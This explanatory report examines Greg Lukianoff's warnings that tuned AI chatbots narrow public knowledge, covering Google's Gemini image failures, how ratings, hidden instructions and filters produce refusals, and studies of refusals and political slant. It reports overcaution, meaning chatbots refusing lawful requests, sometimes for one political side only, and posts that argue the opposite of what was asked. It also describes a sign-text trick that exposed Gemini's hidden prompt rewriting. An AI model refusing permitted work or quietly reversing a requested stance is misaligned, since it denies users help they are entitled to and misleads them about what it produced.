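# Greg Lukianoff's warnings about censorship and political bias in AI chatbots

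## Lukianoff, chatbot tuning and the Gemini images of February 2024

Greg Lukianoff is an American lawyer who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free-speech organisation. Since 2024 he has warned that AI chatbots can limit what the public can learn by declining some questions and favouring one political side on others. His warning grew out of a career spent on campus disputes. At Stanford Law School he concentrated on the First Amendment, the clause of the US Constitution that stops government from abridging speech. FIRE hired him in 2001 as its first director of legal and public advocacy, and FIRE (2006) announced his appointment as president after a national search. The organisation worked only on universities until 2022, when it expanded its work to all of American society and changed the last word of its name from "Education" to "Expression".

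Lukianoff wrote *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018) with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and *The Canceling of the American Mind* (2023) with the journalist Rikki Schlott. He also writes a Substack newsletter called The Eternally Radical Idea. The idea is freedom of speech, which he calls eternally radical because every generation rejects it despite its record (FIRE, *What is the Eternally Radical Idea?*). One lesson of his campus work, that institutions stretch rules made for a decent purpose, also applies to AI. *Don't Teach the Robots to Lie* (Lukianoff and Goldstein, 2025) describes colleges that used rules against racial harassment to stop people from reading. Lukianoff (2024), in *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, had already compared such cases with chatbots that refuse questions on prohibited topics.

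Lukianoff makes two claims about AI. The first is that government regulation would push companies to distort what their systems tell people. His essay with Adam Goldstein, a colleague at FIRE, makes this claim in an attack on state laws on algorithmic discrimination. The second is that companies already distort their systems' answers through tuning, which means everything a company does after a model's initial training to shape what it produces. Google's Gemini images of February 2024, the best-known case of tuning gone wrong, bear on the second claim. Judging that claim requires knowing what can cause a chatbot to refuse a request or show a political lean.

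### How a chatbot comes to refuse or lean

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that engineers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model picks up whatever associations and opinions are common in that writing. The company chooses the collection, or at least the websites it comes from, but nobody decides what the model will associate with the word "doctor". Image generators learn from captioned pictures and pick up biases that nobody chose in the same way. According to an account quoted in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, typing only "woman" into Midjourney, an early image generator that learned from a great deal of digital art on the web, tended to produce a pouting, slightly sexualised white woman.

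After this stage, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so the company tunes it. People write sample answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Then raters compare several answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program learns to predict the raters' picks, and further training moves the chatbot towards answers that this program scores highly. *Google Gemini’s Woke Catechism*, a hostile account of Google's methods published by From the New World, describes much the same sequence. It rightly stresses that initial training takes by far the most data and computing power, but that the later, much smaller sets of examples can change the style of everything the model produces.

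Ratings make it hard to tell which of a chatbot's behaviors the company intended. The company decides what to ask its raters for, but it may not notice what the raters have in common or the combined effect of their scores. If raters penalize an offensive answer severely and a needless refusal only slightly, training will teach the chatbot that refusing is safer, even on topics that nobody listed as off limits.

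Written rules of behaviour are a more open choice. A company writes down what the chatbot should help with, what it should decline and how it should handle disputed questions, then uses the document to instruct raters or to train the model directly. Even a rule requiring neutrality needs someone to define neutral. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised in 2023 to make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as possible, but also conceded, as Jewish World Review reports, that the word means different things to different people. A rule can also apply more widely than its drafters intended. For example, a model told to "avoid harmful stereotypes" might apply that rule to a request for an image of a medieval king and produce a historically inaccurate picture.

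A company can tune a finished model with hidden instructions. It puts text the user never sees in front of the user's message, or has the chatbot rewrite the request before acting on it. This is the easiest form of tuning, because an engineer can change a sentence in the instructions without retraining the model. It is also the most clearly deliberate, although the engineer may badly misjudge what the sentence will do.

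Filters come last. They are separate programs that scan the request or the answer and block what they classify as forbidden. The company picks the categories and the threshold, and a strict threshold blocks harmless requests along with harmful ones. Brown (2024), in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*, asked Gemini for an image of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Gemini replied that it could not depict real-world violence. A general rule about violence is enough to explain that answer, but the answer still kept a government's killing of protesters out of view. Brown also could not tell from the reply whether a filter, a hidden instruction or the ratings had produced it, because all three look the same to the user.

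*Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025), an essay Lukianoff co-wrote for Reason, holds that every AI system embodies choices about which data matter and which goals to pursue. That is true, but a company can choose a goal and still get a result it never wanted, and most of the argument over Gemini was about the difference between what Google intended and what Gemini produced.

### What Gemini drew and what it declined to draw

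In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini, its chatbot previously called Bard, the ability to generate images of people. On 21 February, an X account named End Wokeness posted Gemini's responses to short requests for images of America's Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope. Brown found no white faces in the set, and at least one of the popes was a woman. Other users asked for German soldiers of 1943 and, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, again got almost exclusively people of colour, dressed in Nazi uniforms.

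None of these users had asked for diversity. Gemini wrote a prompt and passed it to a separate image model, Imagen 2, and Platformer reported that Gemini rewrote users' requests in the process to vary the people in them. Some users exposed the additions by ending a request with "with a sign that says" and giving no text for the sign. By one account, such a request for a historically accurate medieval English king produced a king holding a sign that read "black african", because the image model had used the inserted words as the sign's text. This anecdote proves little alone, but it fits the reporting, and Platformer advertised an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, discussed why Gemini rewrites prompts. Platformer's writer had earlier found that OpenAI's ChatGPT also added gender and racial diversity to requests for the company's image generator,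 DALL-E 3.

This kind of rewriting makes sense when a request doesn't specify who the person is. A chatbot rarely knows who is using it, and someone who asks for a person walking a dog may well prefer four different people to four versions of the same one. But a request for the Founding Fathers already specifies who should appear, so rewriting it makes no sense. An instruction that doesn't distinguish these cases will fail on even the simplest historical prompts.

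Gemini also refused requests unevenly. Wolfe (2024), in *AI Contracts Woke Mind Virus*, reported that it would draw a black scientist but not a white one. The political scientist Yascha Mounk described the same pattern with couples. Users who asked for a black or an Asian couple got one, while those who asked for a white couple got a message saying Gemini was "unable to generate images of people based on specific ethnicities and skin tones". Gemini cannot have been following that rule, since it had just drawn couples by ethnicity. A chatbot's explanation for a refusal is also generated text, and is a poor guide to what caused the refusal.

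Gemini's text responses were also uneven. *How Chatbots became Political*, an article from the following month, reports that the text model often refused on grounds of harm to argue or cite facts for one side of an issue, but did not object on those grounds when the politics of the request were reversed. This is viewpoint bias in the strict sense, because the model treated comparable requests differently depending on which side they favoured. Screenshots can show that this happened, but systematic tests are needed to measure how often.

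### Google's explanation

Google stopped Gemini from making images of people on 22 February and promised to release an improved version soon (Fortune, 2024). Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, admitted errors in historical images but said Google would keep reflecting its global user base when prompts were open-ended. On 23 February, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave a fuller account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), which described two separate faults.

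Google had tuned Gemini's image feature to avoid the known failings of image generators and to show a range of people. Raghavan wrote that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The images of the Vikings, the popes and the soldiers were all examples of this overcorrection.

Raghavan said that Gemini had, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended, mistaking some ordinary image prompts for sensitive ones and refusing them outright. He said that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

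Google could fix the overcorrection by varying the people in its images only when the user has not specified them, but to fix the overcaution it would have to change what the model treats as dangerous. Overcorrection gives a user who is trying to learn something a false picture without warning, whereas a refusal at least shows that something is missing.

The post explains the historical images convincingly. A company trying to flatter minorities would hardly have depicted them as Nazi soldiers, but a blunt instruction to vary the people in every image would produce such pictures. The post explains the refusals less well, because general caution about race should have blocked the black couple as well as the white one, and Raghavan offered no reason why it did not. The model may have learned, from ratings or from its initial training text, to treat a request for white people in particular as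 a sign of racist intent. That would produce the observed pattern without anyone having written a rule against white people, but it is a guess, and the post gives too little detail to test it. Raghavan's word "tuning" could mean further training, hidden instructions or both. The post never mentions the rewriting of prompts.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then sent staff a memo promising structural changes, new product guidelines and better checks before launch (Michigan Public, 2024). When Brown tried Gemini for *Reason* magazine's June issue, it produced an image of Pope Francis on request, but it still would not draw a black Viking, and it answered a request for a "white lady" with the recipe for the cocktail. Google began to restore images of people at the end of August 2024, half a year after promising to do so "soon". The restored feature used a newer model, Imagen 3, and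 was at first only for paying subscribers.

### Ideology or a botched repair

Commentators split over what the pictures revealed, and some saw Google's politics in them. Pirate Wires' *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic*, by Mike Solana, blamed "AI safety" experts who are unhappy with the human record and correct it. The investor Paul Graham, whom Wolfe quotes, called the images a self-portrait of Google's corporate culture. Mind Matters (2024) reported that former Google insiders had told The Free Press, an online magazine, that Gemini reflected its makers' intentions. From the New World went furthest and claimed to have found proof of deliberate far-left bias in Google's technical paper. Its argument is circular because it depends on reading the word "diversity" in the paper as a euphemism for hostility to whites and men.

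Others thought Google had tried to fix a real problem and done it badly. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, whom Brown quotes with approval, wrote that Google "did a shoddy job overcorrecting on tech that used to skew racist". Dave Willner, until recently OpenAI's head of trust and safety, told Platformer that the problem could be solved but would take a lot of work, and that the staff responsible probably had neither the resources nor the time. In Time, Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed as co-leader of its Ethical AI team, blamed the company's "inexpert strategy". On this view, Google needed more expertise in AI ethics, whereas Solana thought it had too much.

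The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued for the ideological reading in his newsletter, Stratechery, after first favoring a different explanation. When only the images were in question, he accused Google of timidity, of distorting history to avoid bad press. He changed his mind after seeing Gemini's text answers. Gemini would not help promote meat or write a brief for fossil fuels, and it answered that it was hard to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had caused more harm. Thompson reasoned that a frightened company would not volunteer such opinions. He concluded that Google had come to think it had an obligation to tell users what to believe, and he called for changes of staff up to and including Pichai. He also quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who asked how a company of Google's size had approved the product when a request for Vikings is "the base case, not an edge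 case".

Haste is one answer, and Willner's remark supports it. Another is that testers saw the pictures and found nothing wrong with them, which would reflect Google's culture even if nobody had planned the result. The public evidence is not enough to choose between these. It does count against explanations specific to Google, since DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts in the same way and, as Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt note, Adobe's image tool Firefly had similar problems. On either explanation, Google meant to make its pictures more diverse, did not mean to produce black Nazis, and has never properly explained why Gemini refused to draw white couples but drew black ones.

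Commentators also disagreed about how much any of this mattered. In The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), the columnist Ross Douthat set out the case for laughing it off: there is no single "Truth Engine", and people would abandon a Google search bar that gave Gemini-style results. But he also presented the reply that much depends on how AI develops and whether it remains a more powerful form of search. Mchangama and White were more worried, warning that guardrails on the most widely used systems could turn them into tools for hiding information and enforcing conformity. Jacob Mchangama is a senior fellow at FIRE, but the article gives the two writers' own view.

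Politicians responded quickly. Austin Knudsen, the attorney general of Montana, alleged that Gemini was deliberately inaccurate to serve Google's political preferences, and he sought internal documents. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Google's parent company for everything it held on the moderation of Gemini's text and images. Jordan had chaired the hearing on 6 February at which Lukianoff warned Congress against regulating AI.

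## Lukianoff's case that tuned chatbots can narrow public knowledge

Lukianoff testified fifteen days before Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers spread on X, so his warning was not a response to them. The hearing was about "the weaponization of the federal government", and most of his written testimony concerns what Congress might do to AI. A few sentences near the end concern the chatbots themselves, and he has since developed them in essays. He argues that people find things out by checking one another's claims, that they increasingly do this checking through a few chatbots, and that those chatbots have absorbed the biases of the expert class. If so, the errors that experts share will become harder to find.

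### How the argument runs

In his testimony, Lukianoff defends free speech as a human right, but mostly as a way to learn. He describes the search for knowledge as a "never-ending, arduous, necessarily de-centralized process" of testing and retesting, in which people chip away at what is false without ever being certain of what remains. It has to be decentralised because nobody knows in advance who will spot the mistake. He also wants information to flow when nobody is arguing for anything, and he sees value in expression that looks wrongheaded or useless. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Greg Lukianoff*, he says more bluntly that "you cannot know the world as it is without knowing what people really think", which includes their false beliefs.

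That last point applies to less of what chatbots do than it seems to. A chatbot hides a fact about people if it conceals how many of them believe a conspiracy theory, but it doesn't hide anyone's opinion by declining to write a new argument for the theory. To object to that refusal, Lukianoff has to rely on the other part of his case, that arguments help people find errors no matter who or what produced them.

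Lukianoff wrote a 2025 essay in *Reason* with Philipp Koralus, who directs the Laboratory for Human-Centered AI at Oxford, and Brendan McCord, who founded the Cosmos Institute, FIRE's partner in funding AI projects. They take three rules from John Stuart Mill, who wrote *On Liberty* (1859), and call them "Mill's Trident". The first is to admit that people, including authorities, make mistakes, as they did about Earth-centred astronomy and racial hierarchies. The second is to welcome opposing views, because ideas improve only against strong counterarguments and one perspective rarely covers a complicated issue. The third is to keep questioning even accepted truths, because a correct belief loses its force when nobody re-examines it.

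The third rule is the hardest for a chatbot to follow because it applies when the experts are right. On Mill's view, a student who asks why anyone doubts that vaccines are safe should get the doubters' best arguments along with the replies, because someone who has never heard the arguments cannot say why they fail.

The Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn't seek truth, people do* describes and rejects the objection that Mill is out of date. According to this objection, with five billion people online and AI-powered misinformation, falsehoods may do more harm than open contest does good. The objection has some force for chatbots, because removing falsehoods means discarding claims, and a chatbot that gave every discarded claim equal room would reverse that progress. But Lukianoff's argument requires only that chatbots not hide these claims, and they can still rank them low and explain why.

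How much this matters depends on how often people rely on chatbots. The Reason essay estimates that AI reaches about one-fifth of our waking hours, or roughly three hours a day, based on its own time-use analysis. It doesn't explain the method, and its examples of AI at work include sorted inboxes and song recommendations, so the figure doesn't measure time spent with chatbots. The form of a chatbot's answer is better evidence that chatbots can narrow public knowledge. *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (Hoffman, Lazanski and Stiff, 2026) contrasts a search for Thomas Jefferson, which returns 40,000 results to sort through, with the one authoritative answer that a chatbot gives. Few people look at more than a handful of search results, but even a handful can show them that sources disagree.

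The Cosmos Institute's *A World Unobserved* adds that radio, television and the internet only spread what people had written, which people then judged, whereas AI now also writes and judges. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony, which compares AI to the printing press, the telegraph and the telephone as an aid to sharing information. A chatbot composes its answer, while a press prints whatever the printer sets in type, and Lukianoff's fear of biased chatbots makes sense only because of that difference.

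According to Lukianoff's testimony, trust in expertise and higher education has plummeted, largely because of ideological biases that much of the expert class shares, and the same bias often turns up in AI. The testimony cites no evidence for any of this, though Lukianoff later supplied some on the bias of academics. *Education Links, 6/15/2026* (Kling, 2026) excerpts his account of a report that matched 112,516 faculty members at 55 elite and flagship universities to records of political donations going back to 1979. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, among the furthest-left US senators, would sit only slightly left of centre in a legislature of professors. This probably overstates the lean, because the records include only donors, who are usually more partisan than their colleagues. The data also don't show whether professors' politics caused the loss of trust or whether chatbots inherit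 those politics. A chatbot could inherit them through the scholarship and journalism in its training text or through the people who write its rules, but showing this would require separate evidence.

Experts may agree because they are right, but shared bias is dangerous when it removes the independence that checking depends on. Suppose ten people each examine a claim, and each has a 30% chance of missing an error in it. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If all ten ask the same chatbot and accept its answer, they miss the error whenever the chatbot does. Even a chatbot that missed one error in a hundred would let through more than a thousand times as many errors as the ten independent checkers. Real people read the same textbooks and newspapers, so the true gap is smaller. Lukianoff gives no such calculation, but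 this loss of independence is the best reason to worry about a few similar systems, even when each is quite good.

Lukianoff concludes that without competing models, society may pile up "purported official facts" that do not deserve its trust. The American Civil Liberties Union, which does not share his complaint about experts, describes a similar worst case in which one or a handful of entities control the language models everyone uses and gain a dangerous power to filter what people learn. Both warnings depend on how few systems there are and how similar they are.

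### From regulators to hidden ranking

In his 2024 testimony to Congress, Lukianoff warned mainly about the government, calling regulatory overreach the "most chilling threat". He said that, in a panic, a small number of Americans might decide for everyone else which ideas and even which questions to permit, in the name of "safety" or "alignment", the field's word for making AI act as people intend. He feared a government monopoly on advanced AI or, as he thought likelier, regulatory capture, in which established companies influence the rules to keep rivals out. He raised expert bias only in response to an imagined question about why OpenAI and a few others shouldn't simply dominate. He claimed that companies' systems were already biased, and used this as a reason to avoid rules that would eliminate their competitors.

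FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech* also reports his warning that governments will use AI to censor the internet more efficiently. That danger concerns what people may post and would exist even if every chatbot were even-handed.

By May 2025 the emphasis had moved. The Reason essay imagines AI as a "shadow censor" in a world where hidden ranking rules throttle dissent, companies fear liability, flattering prompts dull people's judgment, and users stop questioning what they read. The essay still covers government censorship, mainly through history and China's firewall, but puts it on a spectrum with fact-checking labels, small "safety-minded" decisions inside organisations, and platforms that remove too much in order to look responsible. The authors point out that constitutional protections were built to check governments, not to oversee private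 AI systems.

The spectrum includes some very different things. A firewall keeps a page from the reader, while a fact-checking label usually leaves the page up and adds a claim about it. The label may be wrong or biased, but under Mill's second rule it is an opposing view. Fear of liability is also hard to place under just one of Lukianoff's two claims, because the company removes the material but does so because of the law.

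Passivity is the most interesting addition because it has nothing to do with bias. A perfectly neutral chatbot could still narrow what people know if they took its answers as final. Flattery, if anything, works against orthodoxy, because a system that agrees with everyone enforces no party line, but it leaves each user's mistakes uncorrected. The essay says that studies show people learn better by asking their own questions, though it names none, and it advises individuals to keep asking questions.

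Lukianoff went further in June 2026, in a passage that Kling (2026) reproduces in *AI links, 6/21/2026*. He wrote that an AI that enforced "elite consensus" would not need to ban books. It could make some questions harder to ask and some conclusions "harder to imagine". This is a bigger claim than the one about refusals and much harder to test, because researchers can count the questions a chatbot declines but not the ones that never occur to its users.

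The same passage also raises the opposite possibility, an AI that "helps us figure out when we’re wrong" and that people use to scrutinise every institution, AI included. In *Lukianoff’s Blind Spot*, Gibb describes the essay's programme as better disconfirmation, meaning organised attempts to prove published claims false. He objects that Lukianoff never tests his own founding assumption, that open, adversarial inquiry corrects itself if the right institutions house it. Gibb thinks it cannot do so while government money sustains the universities that conduct it, and he would end the subsidy. Whether or not that remedy is right, an AI that learned from the same literature as everyone else may share the blind spots it is supposed to find.

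Lukianoff has feared throughout that a few people will decide what everyone else may ask, and the sequence does not show a change of mind. He and Goldstein were still attacking state AI laws in 2025, and testimony to a subcommittee on the misuse of federal power was bound to be mostly about federal power. Lukianoff wrote the Reason essay with two co-authors, and it does not separate his contribution from theirs. The essay never mentions Gemini, although it came out more than a year after the affair.

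### Speech codes and refusals

Lukianoff drew on FIRE's own work when he compared chatbots' refusals with campus speech codes, the rules against hateful speech that he said had led to "absurd results". In a well-known case from 2007, a university in Indianapolis found Keith John Sampson, a student who worked there as a janitor, guilty of racial harassment for reading, in front of co-workers, a book about Notre Dame students who fought the Ku Klux Klan. The university backed down the following year after FIRE and others protested.

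The officials had confused a book about racism with an act of racism, and chatbots can make the same kind of mistake. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini about Lenny Bruce, a comedian convicted of obscenity for his routines. Both praised Bruce for helping to redefine the boundaries of free speech, but refused when the writers asked for specific examples of how he did it.

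But a refusal from ChatGPT is a much weaker restriction than the disciplinary finding Sampson received from the institution that both taught and employed him. The user loses a minute and can open another chatbot, while Sampson couldn't avoid the finding. The user is worse off in one respect, because a refusal doesn't come with the letter, the official to argue with or perhaps the lawsuit that a punished student has.

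How much users gain by switching chatbots depends partly on whether the next one behaves differently. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* mentions Gab AI and Truth Search, which conservative social media companies built to counter the liberal bias of mainstream products. A user who moves to one of these may be choosing a system that agrees with them, which is a free choice but does little to help them find errors. On some topics, the big companies' limits have coincided. *We Tested AI Censorship*, an early comparison by Zeff and Germain, accused the industry of "copying off each other's homework". Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* relays a 2026 finding, from tests of ten commercial models, that AI systems refuse to criticize restrictive leaders more than twice as often.

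Switching is also harder when the chatbot is built into another product. Jacob Mchangama warned in an interview with Big Think that if a few companies dominate AI, the limits they set will carry over into search, email and word processing. People choose a word processor for reasons other than its chatbot, and few would replace one because the chatbot refused to help with a paragraph.

Switching chatbots also helps only if the user notices that something is missing. A refusal is obvious, and a second chatbot will often answer the question. Someone who gets a fluent but incomplete answer has no particular reason to ask elsewhere. The switching objection is therefore weaker against the later essays' worry about hidden ranking than against the testimony's worry about refusals. The comparison to campus speech codes fits refusals better than hidden ranking, since a university can hardly punish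 students without their noticing.

### The child with asthma

The Reason essay illustrates hidden omission with a medical example. In the example, a child's asthma might improve with an off-label treatment, a drug prescribed for a purpose the regulator has not approved. Thousands of people use it successfully, but an AI search may show only "approved" protocols, "burying the lifesaving option". The essay adds that once a few systems become the standard for truth, people might believe that no alternative is worth investigating.

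The case is hypothetical, with no actual drug or chatbot, and within two sentences the treatment goes from something that could help to something that saves lives. It also assumes that the treatment works, which a cautious system would treat as unproven. Asthma flares up and subsides, some children grow out of it, and families tend to try something new when symptoms are at their worst, so thousands of patients could improve after taking a useless drug. Controlled trials are designed to distinguish such improvement from real effects, and a chatbot that puts approved treatments first is passing on the results of the testing and retesting that Lukianoff praises.

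But off-label prescribing is legal in the United States and common in children's medicine, partly because many companies tested their drugs only on adults. A specialist might well raise the option. If the parent asks about it, the chatbot can be cautious without hiding anything by recommending the approved inhaler first, then explaining which other drugs doctors use, what the trials found and why a specialist should decide. If it refuses to discuss those drugs or says no other treatment exists, it keeps the parent from information that ordinary medicine accepts, even if the intent is good.

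The essay's advice to keep asking questions helps mainly parents who suspect there is more to know. It does little for a parent who never thinks to ask. "Censorship" is a strange word for this case, since one more question would have brought out the information, but the child is no better off for that. A sentence in the chatbot's first answer noting that specialists sometimes use other drugs would help more than the essay's advice.

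Companies have a reason to leave that sentence out. A family might sue if a chatbot suggests a drug that harms their child, but not if it fails to mention a drug they have never heard of. A company that fears lawsuits will therefore omit too much, even if everyone there wants the child to get well. This is the strongest part of the asthma example, and it doesn't depend on political bias.

The knowledge argument applies more to researchers than to patients. Doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium caused most of them. A chatbot that steered researchers away from that idea would have delayed the discovery, but if it had urged patients to take antibiotics before anyone had run a trial, it would have been right only by luck.

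## Whether chatbots refuse topics and favour one political side

Lukianoff gave no evidence in his written testimony that chatbots were biased, but he offered an example when questioned at the hearing. A congressman asked for his main concern about AI and censorship on campuses, and Lukianoff named "the inherent bias that we are already baking into it". He said FIRE had asked ChatGPT to write a poem about why Jim Jordan was the best politician in the country, and ChatGPT had refused.

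### The Jim Jordan poem

In the transcript published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), Lukianoff said that FIRE had made the same request for every member of the committee and that ChatGPT had refused only for Republicans. He said it would not praise Jordan or Dan Bishop and wrote only "generic" poems for Matt Gaetz and Harriet Hageman. He called this a comical example and added that the bias was his own side's, since he is on the left.

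Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, soon announced that her staff had got ChatGPT to write a poem about Jordan. She began to read it aloud, but Jordan, who was chairing, cut her off. The hearing record lists twelve poems she submitted, all from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. One praises Plaskett and the other eleven praise Republicans, including all four Lukianoff had named. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, also got a poem about Jordan without trouble. Techdirt's *Congressional Witness Claims ChatGPT Won’t Write Poems Praising Jim Jordan* says it takes three seconds to prove Lukianoff wrong. But its quotation from him ends with the refusal over Jordan and leaves out his claim about the other members.

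Lukianoff had expected this reply. Later in the hearing he said that FIRE had screenshots, and that of course ChatGPT was inconsistent: "It consistently favors one side over the other." If ChatGPT is inconsistent, a successful poem about Jordan does not refute him, because the dispute is about how often it refuses requests about each side.

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed minutes later. The result also depends on the wording of the request and the version of the chatbot, and Lukianoff did not say which version FIRE had used. Plaskett's staff asked for a poem on "how Congressman Jim Jordan" was the best politician, while Lukianoff recalled asking "why Representative Jim Jordan" was. Plaskett's staff also identified Hageman as "Wyoming's Congresswoman", a detail that might be enough to turn a generic poem into a specific one. Neither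 side said how many attempts it had made.

Asking a chatbot only once about each politician can miss a large bias. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests for a poem praising one politician and 5% of requests for a poem praising another. Someone who asks once for each will get both poems about two times in three (0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665) and may conclude that the model treats the politicians alike. A tester needs about 35 runs for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. The tester would typically see ten or eleven refusals for the first politician and one or two for the second.

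FIRE's results are only slightly stronger evidence than a single trial, and they are consistent with Lukianoff's claim but don't establish it. The subcommittee had twelve Republicans and nine Democrats. If FIRE asked once about each member and ChatGPT refused two of the 21 at random, both refusals would fall on Republicans 31% of the time. If the two generic poems also count as failures, the chance that all four fall on Republicans is about 8%, but whether a poem is generic is a matter of taste.

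### Refusals on contested topics

Researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a Vanderbilt University think tank that Jacob Mchangama runs, published a more systematic test in the same month as the hearing. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) gave each of five chatbots 28 requests. Ten asked for the arguments people make for a disputed view, and eighteen asked for a Facebook post defending one. All the requests were lawful, and many were paired with a request for the opposing view.

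On average, the chatbots complied with 94% of requests for arguments but only 39% of requests for posts. Anthropic's Claude explained every argument and wrote none of the posts. The researchers were generous about what counted as compliance. They accepted an answer from Inflection's chatbot, Pi, on why some people oppose transgender women's participation in women's tournaments, although it used 55 words to give the reasons and 92 to argue that they were wrong.

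The pairs of opposing requests are the best evidence from this period for Lukianoff's claim of political bias. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post saying that transgender women should be allowed in women's tournaments, and none would write the opposite. Four would argue against prohibiting abortion, and none would argue for prohibiting it. Four also wrote that COVID-19 had not leaked from a Chinese laboratory, while only one, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, would write that it had. But on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, AI21's chatbot wrote posts for both sides and the other four wrote for neither.

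The chatbots refused to defend the conservative side on both transgender athletes and abortion, and public opinion does not explain which posts they refused. In a 2023 Gallup poll that the report cites, 69% of Americans took the conservative position that transgender athletes should compete only on teams matching their birth gender. On abortion, only a minority held the view that the chatbots declined to defend.

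Claude refused both sides in all of these pairs, so it showed no viewpoint bias, but it was also the least useful of the five to anyone who wanted a post. A high refusal rate and a political lean are separate faults, and a company can reduce the lean by making its chatbot refuse more requests.

The Future of Free Speech (2025) repeated the exercise in August and September 2025, sending 64 requests to each of eight models, or 512 in all. (Mchangama mentioned 268 prompts in an interview with Big Think, but the published totals are 140 for 2024 and 512 for 2025.) The new topics included reparations for slavery, Taiwan's status, and the court ruling that barred the French politician Marine Le Pen from standing for president. This time the researchers also counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request. The table shows the share of requests that each model fulfilled, with the 2024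 figures for the three companies that appear in both rounds.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | All requests, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
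| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

The gains at Google and Anthropic are too large to be due to chance, but the requests differed between the two years, and some of the new ones may have been easier. Small gaps between models, such as Llama's three-answer lead over Gemini, mean little because the researchers submitted each request only once. They also did not break down the 2025 results by political side, so the results don't show whether the one-sided refusals of 2024 have stopped or only become rarer.

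One informal comparison suggests that some one-sided refusals persisted. In Gizmodo's *I Asked AI to Create a Pro-ICE Chant*, a reporter asked for a chant supporting ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Google's and Meta's chatbots wrote one, while ChatGPT and Claude declined, although both had earlier written chants against the agency. When the reporter pointed this out, they defended the earlier chants as "forms of free speech and organizing". The comparison used a single pair of requests and has the same weakness as the Jordan poem.

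The Future of Free Speech also ranked the eight models on "free-speech culture". Only 16 of the 66 points come from answers to the test requests. The rest depend on company commitments, terms of use, openness and similar matters, so a low rank does not necessarily mean that a model refuses often. Grok came first with 65% and Alibaba's Qwen last with 22%. Mistral's model fulfilled 95% of the requests but finished sixth, partly because the company had made no public commitment to free speech and had disclosed almost nothing about the model's training.

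### Answers that change sides

Counting refusals misses cases where a chatbot accepts a request and then argues the other side. Greene and Shapiro (2025) tested for such cases at Princeton in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*. They took 50 headlines from American news outlets ranging from Breitbart to the Daily Kos and had AI models turn them into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models to answer each question both "yes" and "no" and to write a social media post for each answer.

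None of the four models refused any request. Their direct answers took the requested side more than 90% of the time, but their posts were less reliable. When the researchers asked for a post arguing "no", OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 each argued "yes" 22% of the time, while Google's Gemini did so 3% of the time. GPT-4o, though one of the models being tested, also judged which side each post took. Human readers checked some of its classifications and found 89% correct, so it probably misclassified some of these posts. Such errors are very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 3% and 22%, since the questions were the same.

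The reversals do not consistently favour the left or the right. GPT-4o and DeepSeek both tended to defend funding for public broadcasting when they were supposed to attack it, which favours the left. But GPT-4o also balked at posts arguing against free speech, and at a post saying that Elon Musk should face consequences if he funded Democrats. Some requests were also strange. Because the questions presupposed that their headlines were true, a "no" could mean arguing that event organisers need not put safety first, and a model that balks at this is hardly showing political bias. The reversals are more relevant to Lukianoff's later worry about hidden omission, since someone who skims a fluent post may not notice that it argues the opposite of what they requested.

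### Measuring a political lean

The oldest way to measure a chatbot's political lean is to give it a political questionnaire and score its answers as one would a voter's. Researchers who did this in 2023 mostly placed ChatGPT left of centre. The method costs little and is easy to repeat, but it forces the chatbot to pick a side, which users rarely ask it to do. A model forced to agree or disagree with raising the minimum wage might agree, yet still write equally good essays for and against it when a student asks.

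Asking people to judge chatbots' answers comes closer to ordinary use. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Republicans saw it as stronger. People rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least, and they saw less slant when the researchers had told the models to be neutral.

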